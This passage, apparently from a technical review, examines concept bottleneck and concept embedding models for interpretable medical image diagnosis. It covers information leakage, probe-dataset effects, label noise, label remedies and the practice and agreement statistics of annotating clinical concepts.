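The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. An independent bottleneck model identified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly. A hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled units and the new loss term identified 73.3 percent. It predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model, and it improved when the researchers corrected those predictions. Without the new loss term, several leaky models gained little or nothing from corrections. A leaky model can therefore still benefit from corrections,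 but the developer has to train it to do so and test whether it does.

The evidence that the hybrid model remains interpretable is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga compared each species' five largest weights in the hybrid and independent models, and found that an average of 4.3 were the same. But 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the additional 26 points of accuracy must come from something other than the 22 named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful and that a model without leakage would explain no more. This is reasonable if the unnamed information is a real clinical sign, such as a veil. But if it is an artifact, such as a ruler in the image, the dermatologist faces the interpretability gap again, because the listed signs look like the reason for the score but aren't. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate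 concern but treats them as a problem of deep networks in general.

### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, had already proposed a design that keeps additional information and still allows corrections. It represents each concept by two vectors of *m* numbers instead of a single score. One vector, *c*⁺, stands for the concept being present and the other, *c*⁻, for its being absent. The network computes both from the image, along with a probability *p* that the concept is present, and mixes them:

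ĉ = *p* *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors for all *k* concepts, a total of *k* × *m* numbers. The user sees only the *k* probabilities. When she corrects a concept, its probability *p* becomes 1 or 0, so its mixed vector becomes *c*⁺ or *c*⁻.

Suppose *m* is 2, and for one lesion the vectors for irregular vessels are *c*⁺ = (2, 1) and *c*⁻ = (0, 1). With *p* = 0.9, the mixture is (1.8, 1). If the dermatologist sets *p* to 0, the mixture becomes (0, 1). The first number, which represents the vessels, is now zero. The second is unchanged, so if it represents the veil, the mixture still contains that evidence.

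To prepare the label predictor for corrections, the researchers randomly replace some of the predicted probabilities with the true labels during training, a procedure they call RandInt. In Espinosa Zarlenga's later experiment with 22 bird concepts, concept embedding models trained without RandInt did not benefit from corrections unless they were trained with the new loss term instead.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that concept embedding models are at least as accurate as ordinary networks and gain more from corrections than standard bottleneck models do. However, the probabilities on the screen no longer determine the output. Another lesion might have the same probability of 0.9 but the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 0). Its mixture would be (1.8, 0), so the model could give it a different diagnosis even though the dermatologist saw the same explanation for both lesions. Saralajew and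 colleagues confirmed the problem on the bird data, where they could not reconstruct the models' predictions from the concept scores. The design also doesn't reduce the labelling work, because the training loss still compares every probability with a concept label.

### Letting users choose the concepts

A vocabulary of 112 concepts is too long to check during a consultation. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) lets users choose which concepts the model may use for a particular case, without retraining it. The model also receives a list of ones and zeros that marks which concepts are in use. If unused concepts were only set to 0, the label predictor could not distinguish "no irregular vessels" from "ignore the vessels". During training, the list changes at random from one batch of images to the next, so the label predictor learns to work with any selection.

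The software can also propose which concepts to use. It starts with all of them and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the prediction least uncertain. For the bird data, Barker and colleagues sorted the concepts into 28 groups, such as "wing colour". Six groups were enough for an accuracy of 76.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for all 28. Each correction also had a larger effect when fewer concepts were used.

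Thirty online workers each looked at 30 bird photographs and selected the concepts they considered relevant to identifying the species. The model was less accurate with their selections than with random selections of the same size. The workers preferred general properties, such as shape and bill length, to more informative ones, such as nape colour, which some of them did not understand. They weren't bird experts, so dermatologists might choose better from a list of signs they know.

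Users may also want to exclude a sensitive concept, such as a person's sex. Barker and colleagues caution that this removes only the explicit dependence on the concept. Other concepts may be correlated with sex, and the label predictor learned its weights while the excluded concept was still available.

### Short sequences of concepts

A short explanation is of little use if the concepts in it are wrong. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAP*, measured what share of a model's correct diagnoses used at least one wrongly predicted concept. Across five medical datasets, the share was 27.1 percent with the best existing method for selecting concepts one at a time and 9.6 percent with their own method, ReCAP.

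ReCAP starts with a trained concept predictor, which can answer "yes", "no" or, if it is too uncertain, nothing at all. After each answer, the method chooses the next concept to ask about. It measures the remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis as *G* = 1 − Σ *p*(*y*)², where *p*(*y*) is the current probability of each diagnosis. *G* is 0.5 when melanoma and nevus are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The next concept is the one with the smallest value of

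Σ *p*(*a*)³ *G*(*a*)

where *a* runs over the possible answers, *p*(*a*) is the probability of each, and *G*(*a*) is the uncertainty that would remain after it.

Suppose melanoma and nevus are equally likely. Irregular vessels are present in half of such cases. The probability of melanoma rises to 0.9 if they are present and falls to 0.1 if they are absent. *G* is 0.18 either way, so the sum is 2 × 0.5³ × 0.18 = 0.045. Streaks are present in only a tenth of cases but would make melanoma certain. If they are absent, the probability of melanoma is 0.44 and *G* is 0.49, so the sum is 0.9³ × 0.49 = 0.36. ReCAP selects irregular vessels first because their sum is lower. It stops once the diagnosis is sufficiently certain, then removes any concept that made almost no difference.

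ReCAP diagnosed one melanoma in the PH2 dataset using three concepts, all predicted correctly: a blue-whitish veil, an atypical pigment network and the absence of regular dots and globules. Three other methods also diagnosed melanoma, but each relied on one or two wrongly predicted concepts. Across the five datasets, ReCAP averaged 2.02 concepts per case and 85.8 percent accuracy, compared with 4.71 concepts and 83.8 percent for the best existing method.

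The method has a mathematical guarantee about how well it chooses concepts, but not about whether its predictions are correct. For a fixed number of questions, choosing the best next concept each time achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of the value of the best possible strategy, where value means how well the answers separate cases with different diagnoses. The guarantee assumes exact probabilities, weakens when the method has to estimate them, and applies before any concepts are removed. On the knee X-rays, where Nahiduzzaman and colleagues could compute the best strategy, ReCAP achieved at least 98.9 percent of that strategy's value.

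Part of the improvement in correctness comes from making fewer claims. If each claim is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, two claims are both right in 90 percent of cases, and five are all right in only 77 percent. But the number of claims isn't the only factor, because on a dataset of blood cells, more than 90 percent of ReCAP's explanations were free of errors whether it used two concepts or ten, while most other methods became less reliable as the number grew. On PH2, about one explanation in five still contained a wrong sign.

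## How wrong or ill-matched labels distort explanations

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues counted a sign as wrong when the model's prediction disagreed with the dataset's label. If the label is wrong, a model that repeats the error passes this kind of check. Correct labels can also mislead, for example when they belong to images unlike the network's training images, or when they describe a whole class rather than the image shown.

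### Two probe datasets, two explanations

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same network twice with the same methods, changing only the probe dataset. The network sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. The probe datasets were ADE20K, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

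Their simplest method fits a logistic regression to reproduce the network's output from the concept labels alone, without using the network's internals. The concepts with the largest weights become the explanation for the class. The table shows the results for four scenes.

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20K | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
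| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

A developer who saw only the Pascal column might conclude that the network recognises hockey arenas by toys and roads, and look for a fault that may not exist.

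The images account for much of the difference. Dogs appear in 12.0 percent of the Pascal images but 0.5 percent of the ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room around it, whereas ADE20K's show whole rooms. The regression can use only concepts that occur in the probe images, and it will use any that happen to vary with the network's output there.

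Ramaswamy and colleagues also repeated Network Dissection, which names a unit after the concept whose masks it matches best. They compared the names of 123 units when using ADE20K and when using Pascal. Some differences were harmless, such as "plant" with one dataset and "potted plant" with the other. But the main text counts 60 units with very different names, and the appendix counts 69. One unit was "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal, and another was "tent" with one dataset and "bus" with the other. Two different names could both be right if the unit responds to two unrelated things, but only 7 of the 69 units in the appendix passed the method's cut-off of 0.04 for both concepts.

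For TCAV, they fitted two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each dataset, and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average was close to zero (0.078 in the text and 0.087 in the accompanying table). The similarity was only 0.267 even for "ceiling", and it was −0.024 for "rock".

Two such vectors can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the ADE20K vector for a concept is (1, 0), the Pascal vector is (0.08, 0.997), and the gradient of the class score is (0.5, −0.5). The directional derivative is 0.5 with the first vector and about −0.46 with the second, so the concept appears to raise the score in one analysis and lower it in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared only the vectors, not the TCAV scores, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

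Testing each vector on held-back images from its own dataset would not have revealed the problem, because both sets of vectors detected their concepts well there, with an average AUC of 92.0 percent for ADE20K and 88.1 percent for Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation applies only to images like those in the probe dataset, and they recommend choosing probe images that resemble the network's training data. This is difficult in dermatology, where a hospital that wants labelled signs may have to borrow a small collection of images of other patients, taken with different equipment.

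### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Most people would take the explanation "bathroom, because of the bathtub" to mean that the network detects the bathtub and concludes from it that the room is a bathroom. That is hard to believe if the network can recognise bathrooms much more reliably than bathtubs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers to detect concepts from the features of a standard image network. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks images that show the concept above those that don't. Common concepts tend to score higher on this measure, so the researchers adjusted the scores as if every concept were as rare as a single class.

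The median was 7.6 percent for the Broden concepts and 37.5 percent for the scene classes. On the bird photographs of CUB, it was 2.3 percent for the concepts and 65.9 percent for the species.

Explanations can include concepts that are harder to learn than the scene they explain. This happened in all ten scenes examined with interpretable basis decomposition, a post hoc method that splits a class score into contributions from concept vectors and a remainder. Every scene had at least one such concept among its top five. For bathrooms, all five were harder to learn. The bathroom class scored 43.3 percent, while the toilet scored 39.9, the shower 18.8, the countertop 12.6, the bathtub 11.1 and the screen door 9.6.

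A likely reason is that the vector for "bathtub" represents the whole bathroom. Most pictures of bathtubs are pictures of bathrooms, so a classifier can separate them from other images by recognising the room. If so, using the "bathtub" concept to explain why a model predicted "bathroom" is circular.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because an entire network had learned to recognise the scenes, while each concept had only a linear classifier and sometimes little more than ten positive examples. A class can also be easier to learn than any of the concepts that support it, because a classifier can combine weak evidence from several concepts. If three detectors are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 90 percent of the time.

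A network could combine poor detections of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub into a good detection of a bathroom, so Ramaswamy and colleagues go too far when they call learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation. But a user who reads "bathtub" in an explanation needs to know that the vector behind the word responds to bathtubs, and a value of 11.1 percent gives little assurance of that. The same doubt applies to dermoscopy, where the classifiers that Nicolson and colleagues fitted to clinical signs were at best 75 percent accurate.

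### One label for a whole species

Many results on concept bottleneck models come from CUB, so it matters how its labels were made. For each photograph, one online worker recorded which of 312 attributes were present and rated each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). Koh and colleagues then took a majority vote within each species. They labelled an attribute "present" in every photograph of a species if workers had marked it in most of them, and "absent" in every photograph otherwise. They kept only the 112 attributes that were present for at least ten species.

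The vote removes some of the workers' mistakes, but it also removes real differences between birds. Suppose a species has 60 photographs, and the crown is red only in the 20 that show adult males. The vote labels the crown "not red" in all 60. If most photographs show black legs, the vote labels the legs "black" in every photograph, including those where the bird is sitting on them.

The resulting labels match the workers' own answers in only 82 percent of cases. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether hesitant answers explained the mismatch, but keeping only the answers with the highest certainty, about 55 percent of the total, raised agreement only to 84 percent. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker reported seeing the attribute and the species label marked it as absent.

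High concept accuracy is therefore suspicious. A model whose output exactly matched what the workers saw would score 82 percent against the species labels, yet the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues scored about 97 percent. A model can score that high only by recognising the species and giving its typical attributes, whether or not they are visible. When Saralajew and colleagues trained similar models on the labels for individual photographs, concept accuracy was only about 80 percent. Even these models may not have detected the attributes themselves, because a model that recognised every species and gave the attributes listed for it in the species table would also score about 82 percent against these labels.

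They also tested how well the concepts alone identify a bird by giving several kinds of classifier the workers' answers for all 112 concepts and no image. The best one identified 37.5 percent of the birds correctly, whereas many published models exceed 70 percent. Saralajew and colleagues caution that 37.5 percent is not a strict upper bound. The answers contain errors, and a yes-or-no label discards degrees that an image shows, such as how strongly a beak curves. The gap is a reason to find out where the published models' additional accuracy comes from, but it doesn't prove that a model ignores its concepts.

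#### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Saralajew and colleagues trained networks on the species-level concept labels alone, froze the concept scores and fitted a linear classifier to identify the species from those scores. With an ordinary network, whose features can draw on the whole image, the classifier was right 72 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 43 percent with a network in which each feature depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels, and to 16 percent with patches 9 pixels wide.

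So most of the species information in the ordinary network's concept scores came from beyond a small patch. Some of it may be legitimate, because a wing's shape doesn't fit into 33 pixels. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8 to 90.4 percent, and the two networks may differ in more than patch size. But 43 percent is close to what the workers' answers support.

The patches also showed which part of the bird produced each score. With species-level labels, the patch with the strongest response was near the correct part for 80 percent of head concepts but only 18 percent of body concepts. The head distinguishes species particularly well, and all photographs of a species share the same labels, so a model can predict the colour of the belly from the head as well as it can predict the colour of the beak. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59 percent for the head and 46 percent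 for the body.

Finally, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the patch-based model, where scores range from −1 to 1, it fell by 0.437 on average, which was 0.355 more than after blurring a random area. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, but blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

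A concept embedding model's scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034. That was just 0.017 more than after blurring a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 percent of cases, so a user would have seen a new answer beside almost the same list of concepts. The two models' figures are not directly comparable, because a probability close to 1 can barely move even when the evidence behind it weakens considerably.

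Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, but these labels should make corrections unreliable. Suppose every training photograph of a red-winged species has the label "red wing: present". In a new photograph the wing is hidden, so a user changes the entry to "absent". No training example of this species had that value, so the change shifts the label predictor toward other species, and an accurate correction makes the prediction worse.

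### Random errors

Annotators also make plain mistakes, and researchers study the effect by deliberately adding more. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped a share of the concept labels at random between "present" and "absent", then trained bottleneck models on them. They used CUB and AwA2, a collection of 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. The table shows accuracy in percent for models with independent training. The "all corrected" column gives accuracy after the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its correct label.

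| Labels flipped | CUB: species | CUB: concepts | CUB: species, all corrected | AwA2: animal | AwA2: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 86.5 | 78.5 |
| 20% | 50.3 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 78.1 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 85.4 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 75.3 |

With 40 percent of the labels flipped, the bird model was almost useless, although its average concept accuracy was still 85.4 percent. The average is misleading because the damage was very uneven. About 23 percent of the concepts, which Park and colleagues call susceptible, lost more accuracy than average. Accuracy on these concepts fell to 39.6 percent, while accuracy on the others stayed at 98.6 percent. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible.

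Rare concepts are particularly vulnerable to labelling errors. In the ISIC challenge data, 100 of 2,594 images show streaks. If annotators mislabelled 10 percent of the images with streaks and 10 percent of those without, they would correctly apply the label "streaks" to 90 images, but would also apply it to about 249 images without streaks. Only 27 percent of the images labelled "streaks" would then show any, even though 90 percent of all the labels were correct.

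The number of images also matters, because a network with enough examples can average out random label flips. AwA2 has about 750 images per class and CUB about 60, which probably helps explain why the animal model withstood having 20 percent of its labels wrong so much better than the bird model.

#### Errors that corrections cannot repair

Users may not be able to repair the damage by correcting concepts. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, correcting all 112 concepts raised the bird model's accuracy to only 53.1 percent, less than the model trained on clean labels achieved with no corrections. Under independent training, the label predictor had also learned from the wrong labels, so it gave the concepts the wrong weights. For one sparrow, the weight of "grey back", normally among the most important concepts, fell to nearly zero.

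The other figures in that column probably overstate how well the models perform. The "correct" values come from the species-level table, so a researcher who enters all 112 of them practically gives the model the species. Park and colleagues also deliberately entered some wrong values to imitate user mistakes. The model trained on clean labels lost little accuracy when a few values were wrong, but models trained on flipped labels lost much more.

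Joint training can hide the harm that wrong labels do to explanations. With 40 percent of the concept labels flipped, a jointly trained model still identified 81.7 percent of the AwA2 animals, compared with 88.8 percent for clean labels, but its concept accuracy fell from 77.8 to 57.4 percent, not far above guessing. The model can make up for bad concept labels by leakage, which means passing information about the class through concept scores that no longer measure the concepts they are named after. A hospital that monitored only diagnostic accuracy would notice little, even if two in five entries in the explanations its doctors read were wrong.

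Errors in the class labels do much less harm than errors in the concept labels. Park and colleagues found that flipping both kinds of label was hardly worse than flipping the concept labels alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses artificial boards of handwritten digits that are valid or invalid according to a known rule. With 30 percent of the class labels wrong, an ordinary network lost about 20 points of accuracy and a bottleneck model about 5. A bottleneck model that used the rule itself, instead of learning one, lost no accuracy. The melanoma system of Chanda and colleagues has a fixed rule of this kind, but such a rule does not protect against wrong concept labels, because the concept predictor still learns from them.

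Missing labels are less harmful than wrong ones. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) compared the two in models whose concept labels are spread over several institutions. On one dataset, hiding 90 percent of the concept labels left task accuracy essentially unchanged and lowered concept accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Corrupted labels did more damage overall because they contradict the correct ones. An annotator who cannot tell whether a lesion has streaks should therefore leave the entry blank, if the training method can skip blank entries.

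#### Remedies

One of the two remedies Park and colleagues tested was sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards weights at which the error stays low even if the weights change slightly. A network that has memorised individual wrong labels tends not to have this property. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, the method raised accuracy on the birds from 50.3 to 54.2 percent. Accuracy rose by a similar amount with clean labels, so the method helps in general, not only when labels are wrong.

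The other remedy is to have users correct the most uncertain concepts first, meaning those with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. In the model trained with 20 percent of the labels flipped, five random corrections raised accuracy from 50.3 to 56.2 percent, while five corrections of the most uncertain concepts raised it to 71.2 percent. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, neither remedy helped much, and the model identified only 12.4 percent of the birds even with both remedies and ten corrections.

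Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed the training loss to allow for wrong concept labels. They point out that training creates wrong labels even in a perfect dataset, because developers routinely crop images at random, and a crop may remove the wing but not its label. Their loss samples a value for each concept from the model's own prediction and assumes only that the recorded label is preferable to that value, not that it is correct. If the two agree, the model doesn't change.

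The new loss weakens each adjustment. If the model gives the recorded label a probability *p*, the usual loss pushes it towards that label with a strength of 1 − *p*, and the new loss with a strength of (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.5, the strength falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort the adjustments less in absolute terms. But the adjustments from correct labels also shrink, so the proof doesn't show whether the model learns better, and the experiments are stronger evidence on that question.

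In one of these, the share of flipped labels rose from 10 percent where the CUB workers had answered "definitely" to 40 percent where they were least certain. This is more realistic than flipping all labels at the same rate. A jointly trained bottleneck model identified 73.3 percent of the birds with the usual loss and 79.3 percent with the new one. The average AUC for the concepts rose from 0.876 to 0.913. Models trained with the new loss also kept most of their benefit from corrections until the share of flipped labels reached about 40 percent.

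All these experiments flip labels at random. If a clinician always mistakes hairs for streaks, however, no amount of data will average out the error. Neither remedy has been shown to help with such systematic errors.

### Checking a labelled set

A developer can test how well a probe dataset suits a trained network without concept labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the scene network's last layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the network's original outputs. The new layer's outputs matched the originals in 63.7 percent of cases on Pascal and 75.7 percent on ADE20K. For a bottleneck model on CUB, where the probe images resembled the training images, the figure was 89.3 percent. If a layer with access to all the network's features can't reproduce the outputs from the probe images, an explanation limited to a few named concepts is unlikely to do better. If two labelled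 datasets are available, the developer can also produce each explanation once with each dataset and discard concepts whose effect changes direction.

For each concept, the developer should report how well a classifier detects it on new images, alongside the same measure for the class. Concepts with very low values should not appear in explanations, even if their weights are large. If this removes signs that doctors care about, the remedy is to collect more labelled examples of those signs.

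If the labels come from a table of classes, someone has to compare a sample of them with the images. The developer can also train a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis from the image-level concept labels alone, as Saralajew and colleagues did for birds. If the full model is far more accurate than this classifier, the named concepts may not account for its decisions. To test whether a concept score depends on the relevant part of the image, the developer can cover that part and see whether the score changes, but this requires knowing where the part is. Covering the background requires only an outline of the object. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) used background masking and found that models with high concept accuracy can still rely on scattered or mixed evidence for their concepts.

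To estimate the rate of random errors, a second annotator can relabel part of the data without seeing the first labels. For every concept, the sample should contain enough entries labelled "present" and enough labelled "absent". In the example with streaks, about 90 labels in a random sample of 100 images would be correct, but only about 13 of the images would be labelled "present". In a sample of 100 images labelled "present", about 73 would have no streaks. Where two experts disagree, however, it may be unclear which of them is wrong.

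## Labelling an existing dataset by hand

A developer who needs concept labels can use an existing labelled dataset or have people label her own images. Few ready-made sets exist, and *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) lists the cost and availability of concept labels among the field's well-known problems. The table shows some of the most widely used sets. The figures for mammograms and lung scans come from Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, who prepared both sets for training concept bottleneck models.

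| Dataset | Domain | Images | Concepts | Form of label | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | Dermoscopy | 200 | 7 | Image-level | Experts |
| derm7pt | Dermoscopy | 1,011 | 7 | Image-level | Experts |
| ISIC 2018 | Dermoscopy | 2,594 | 5 | Masks | Experts |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermoscopy | 3,611 | 18 | Image-level, with regions | 14 dermatologists |
| SkinCon | Clinical photographs of skin | 3,886 | 48 | Image-level | One dermatologist |
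| OAI | Knee X-rays | 36,369 | 18 | Image-level | Experts |
| CBIS-DDSM | Mammograms | 3,564 | 18 for masses, 14 for calcifications | Image-level | Radiologists |
| LIDC-IDRI | Lung nodules on CT | 1,417 | 7 | Graded scores | Radiologists |
| CUB | Birds | 11,788 | 312 | Image-level, often converted to class-level | Online workers |
| AwA2 | Animals | 37,322 | 85 | Class-level | Volunteers and researchers |
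| CelebA | Faces | 202,599 | 40 | Image-level | A labelling company |

IDRiD has masks like those of the ISIC set, but they mark signs of diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) also uses ultrasound images with concept labels. These sets cover only a few medical specialties, plus birds, animals and faces. Most of the medical sets serve a single diagnosis, and SkinCon is the main exception. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests its method on birds, flowers, animals, everyday objects, skin lesions and chest X-rays, but could use human concept labels only for the birds and animals.

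Some of the sets are also less complete than they look. Daneshjou and colleagues point out that the knee X-rays have detailed labels only when the arthritis is above a certain severity. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) keeps only the eight most balanced CelebA attributes, those that are neither very common nor very rare.

A hospital whose problem lies outside these domains has to organise its own labelling. The team draws up a vocabulary, defines each concept, tests both on a few images, measures how well the annotators agree, labels the remaining images and settles disagreements. SkinCon and the dataset of Chanda and colleagues both add concept labels to existing image collections, but they differ in several of these steps.

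### Vocabulary, definitions and a pilot

The list of concepts usually starts from clinical guidelines. For mammograms, a standard reporting system called BI-RADS supplies terms for the shape and margin of a mass. For SkinCon, two dermatologists with five and six years of experience drew up the list before they looked at the images. They picked terms for the most common shapes, sizes, colours and textures from the clinical lexicon and a widely used textbook, and kept those they both approved.

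No guideline exists for telling melanomas from nevi under a dermatoscope, so Chanda and colleagues combined criteria from several published schemes. They revised the criteria after comments from the annotators and from dermatologists in a pilot study. A panel of dermatologists approved the German list, and two dermatologists approved the English translation.

Written definitions matter most where two terms are close in meaning. A macule is a flat lesion less than 1 cm across, and a patch is a larger one. SkinCon's labeller received no detailed definitions, since dermatologists learn these terms in training. But a photograph without a ruler does not show whether a lesion measures 0.8 or 1.2 cm, and Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that judging size from an image is subjective. A definition written for photographs could require the annotator to leave the entry blank in such cases, or could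 merge the two terms into "flat lesion".

A pilot also shows how many images are unusable. SkinCon's labeller marked 460 of the 3,690 images from the Fitzpatrick17k collection, or one in eight, "do not use". A pilot of 100 images would have given a fair estimate of that share.

It would also have shown which concepts would be rare. In the Fitzpatrick17k images, redness appears 2,139 times and "plaque" 1,967 times, while "grey", "blue" and four other terms appear five times each. Daneshjou and colleagues set a minimum of 50 images per concept because the accuracy of their linear concept classifiers stopped improving at about that number. Only 22 terms reach this minimum in the Fitzpatrick17k images. They also labelled 656 photographs from the Diverse Dermatology Images collection, but according to the published counts, these raise the number of usable terms only to 25.

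Random sampling is a poor way to fill such gaps. If five usable images in 3,230 show "grey", finding 50 would take about 32,000 images, nearly twice the size of the whole Fitzpatrick17k collection. A team that needs more examples of the concept has to search for them, for example among diagnoses in which it is common.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two dermatologists look for streaks in the same 100 images. Each marks 20 images, and they agree on 10 of these.

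| | Second dermatologist: present | Second dermatologist: absent |
|---|---|---|
| First dermatologist: present | 10 | 10 |
| First dermatologist: absent | 10 | 70 |

They gave the same answer for 80 images, so their raw agreement is 0.80. This sounds good, but most of it comes from images in which neither saw streaks, and two people who marked 20 images at random would also agree on most of those. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

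κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Two random annotators would both answer "present" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of cases and both answer "absent" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no more than chance.

Correcting for chance matters most for rare signs. If each dermatologist marked streaks in two images, with none in common, raw agreement would be 0.96 but kappa would be slightly below zero. After a result like this in a pilot, the team can rewrite the definition, discuss examples with the annotators or drop the concept.

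Daneshjou and colleagues checked SkinCon's labels twice and reported raw agreement both times. First, a dermatologist reviewed the terms already marked in 323 images and accepted 1,056 of 1,082, or 97.6 percent. The reviewer saw only the marked terms, so this check could not reveal any that the labeller had missed. People also tend to accept an answer already on the screen. In the second check, two other dermatologists independently labelled 956 images. They agreed with the original labels 94 percent of the time overall and 92 percent for the Fitzpatrick17k images.

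The second check is better evidence, but much of its 92 percent agreement could be due to chance. The 1,082 labels in the first check amount to about 3.3 terms per image, or 7 percent of the 48 on the list. If the 92 percent covers every combination of image and term, and both annotators mark 7 percent of them, chance agreement is 0.87 and kappa is about 0.39. This estimate is rough because it pools common and rare terms, but it shows why a dataset's publishers should report kappa for each concept.

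### Labelling with the diagnosis in view

One dermatologist labelled all of SkinCon, while Chanda and colleagues recruited 14. One of the 14 annotated all 3,611 images and the others annotated 200 to 300 lesions each, so at least two people examined every lesion. The dermatologists chose the relevant criteria from the list and marked the regions where they saw them.

The annotators knew the biopsy-confirmed diagnosis and were asked to explain it. This prevented misdiagnoses from causing errors in the labels, but a dermatologist who knows that a lesion is a nevus will look for reasons to call it one and may overlook a grey pattern. The vocabulary made this more likely, because every nevus criterion except "melanoma simulator" implies that the lesion has no distinct melanoma features. The labels may therefore correlate with the diagnosis more strongly than the visible signs do, much as class-level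 labels would.

The instruction to choose relevant criteria has a similar effect. If the annotator has already selected polymorphous vessels and black dots, she may not add the grey patterns. A missing criterion can mean that the sign was absent, that she overlooked it or that she didn't need it for her explanation. If the developer wants to know whether each sign is present, it is safer to hide the diagnosis and require a yes or no for every concept, although this takes longer.

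### Settling disputes

Chanda and colleagues labelled a criterion as present if any annotator had selected it. This rule, called the union, catches more true signs than a single annotator would, but it also keeps every false one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lesions have streaks, and each annotator finds streaks in 80 percent of the lesions that have them and sees them by mistake in 5 percent of the others. If the annotators' errors are independent, the possible rules give these results:

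| Rule for "present" | Lesions labelled correctly | Lesions labelled falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's answer | 80 | 45 |
| Either of two annotators | 96 | 88 |
| Both of two annotators | 64 | 2 |
| At least two of three annotators | 90 | 7 |

If lesions were labelled "streaks" whenever either of two annotators marked them, almost half of the lesions with that label would have no streaks. A third annotator improves the labels considerably. To save time, the third annotator can decide only the cases where the first two disagree, which gives the same result as a majority vote among three.

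Taking the union of the annotators' labels can also spread one person's habit through a dataset. One of the 14 dermatologists selected "melanoma simulator" for most nevus images, and the union kept the label on all of them. The trained system then gave "melanoma simulator" as its most common explanation for a nevus, and many clinicians who later used the system did not agree with that explanation. A majority rule among three annotators would have removed the label wherever the other two had not chosen it.

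### What "ground truth" means here

The clinicians who later tested the system first diagnosed lesions without AI advice and picked criteria from the same list. Several of them saw each lesion, so Chanda and colleagues could compare their choices in 5,165 pairs. The researchers used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared criteria divided by the sum of the numbers each clinician selected. If one clinician chooses grey patterns and polymorphous vessels and another chooses grey patterns and black dots, the coefficient is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

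The average was 0.28. The median was close to zero, so in about half of the pairs the two clinicians shared few or no criteria.

Some of this disagreement is about the diagnosis. The clinicians' balanced accuracy without AI was 66 percent. If their errors were independent, two clinicians would give the same diagnosis about 55 percent of the time, and those who gave different diagnoses would seldom share any criteria, so the average overlap among pairs with the same diagnosis would be about 0.5. But difficult lesions mislead many clinicians at once, so this average is probably between 0.28 and 0.5. Two clinicians may also notice the same signs but list different ones as their reasons, so the coefficient does not directly measure what they can see.

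The contrast with SkinCon's 92 percent is smaller than it appears, because the Dice coefficient ignores signs that both people left out. On the same rough assumptions as before, SkinCon's annotators would each mark 7 percent of the image-term combinations, with 3 percent marked by both, which gives a Dice coefficient of 2 × 3 / (7 + 7) = 0.43.

Developers call the labels they train and test on "ground truth". The name is reasonable for the diagnosis, since a pathologist has examined the tissue. But no biopsy can confirm a concept such as grey patterns, so its label records the judgement of particular dermatologists, and others would have produced different labels. A concept accuracy of 90 percent means that a model matches those dermatologists' labels 90 percent of the time.

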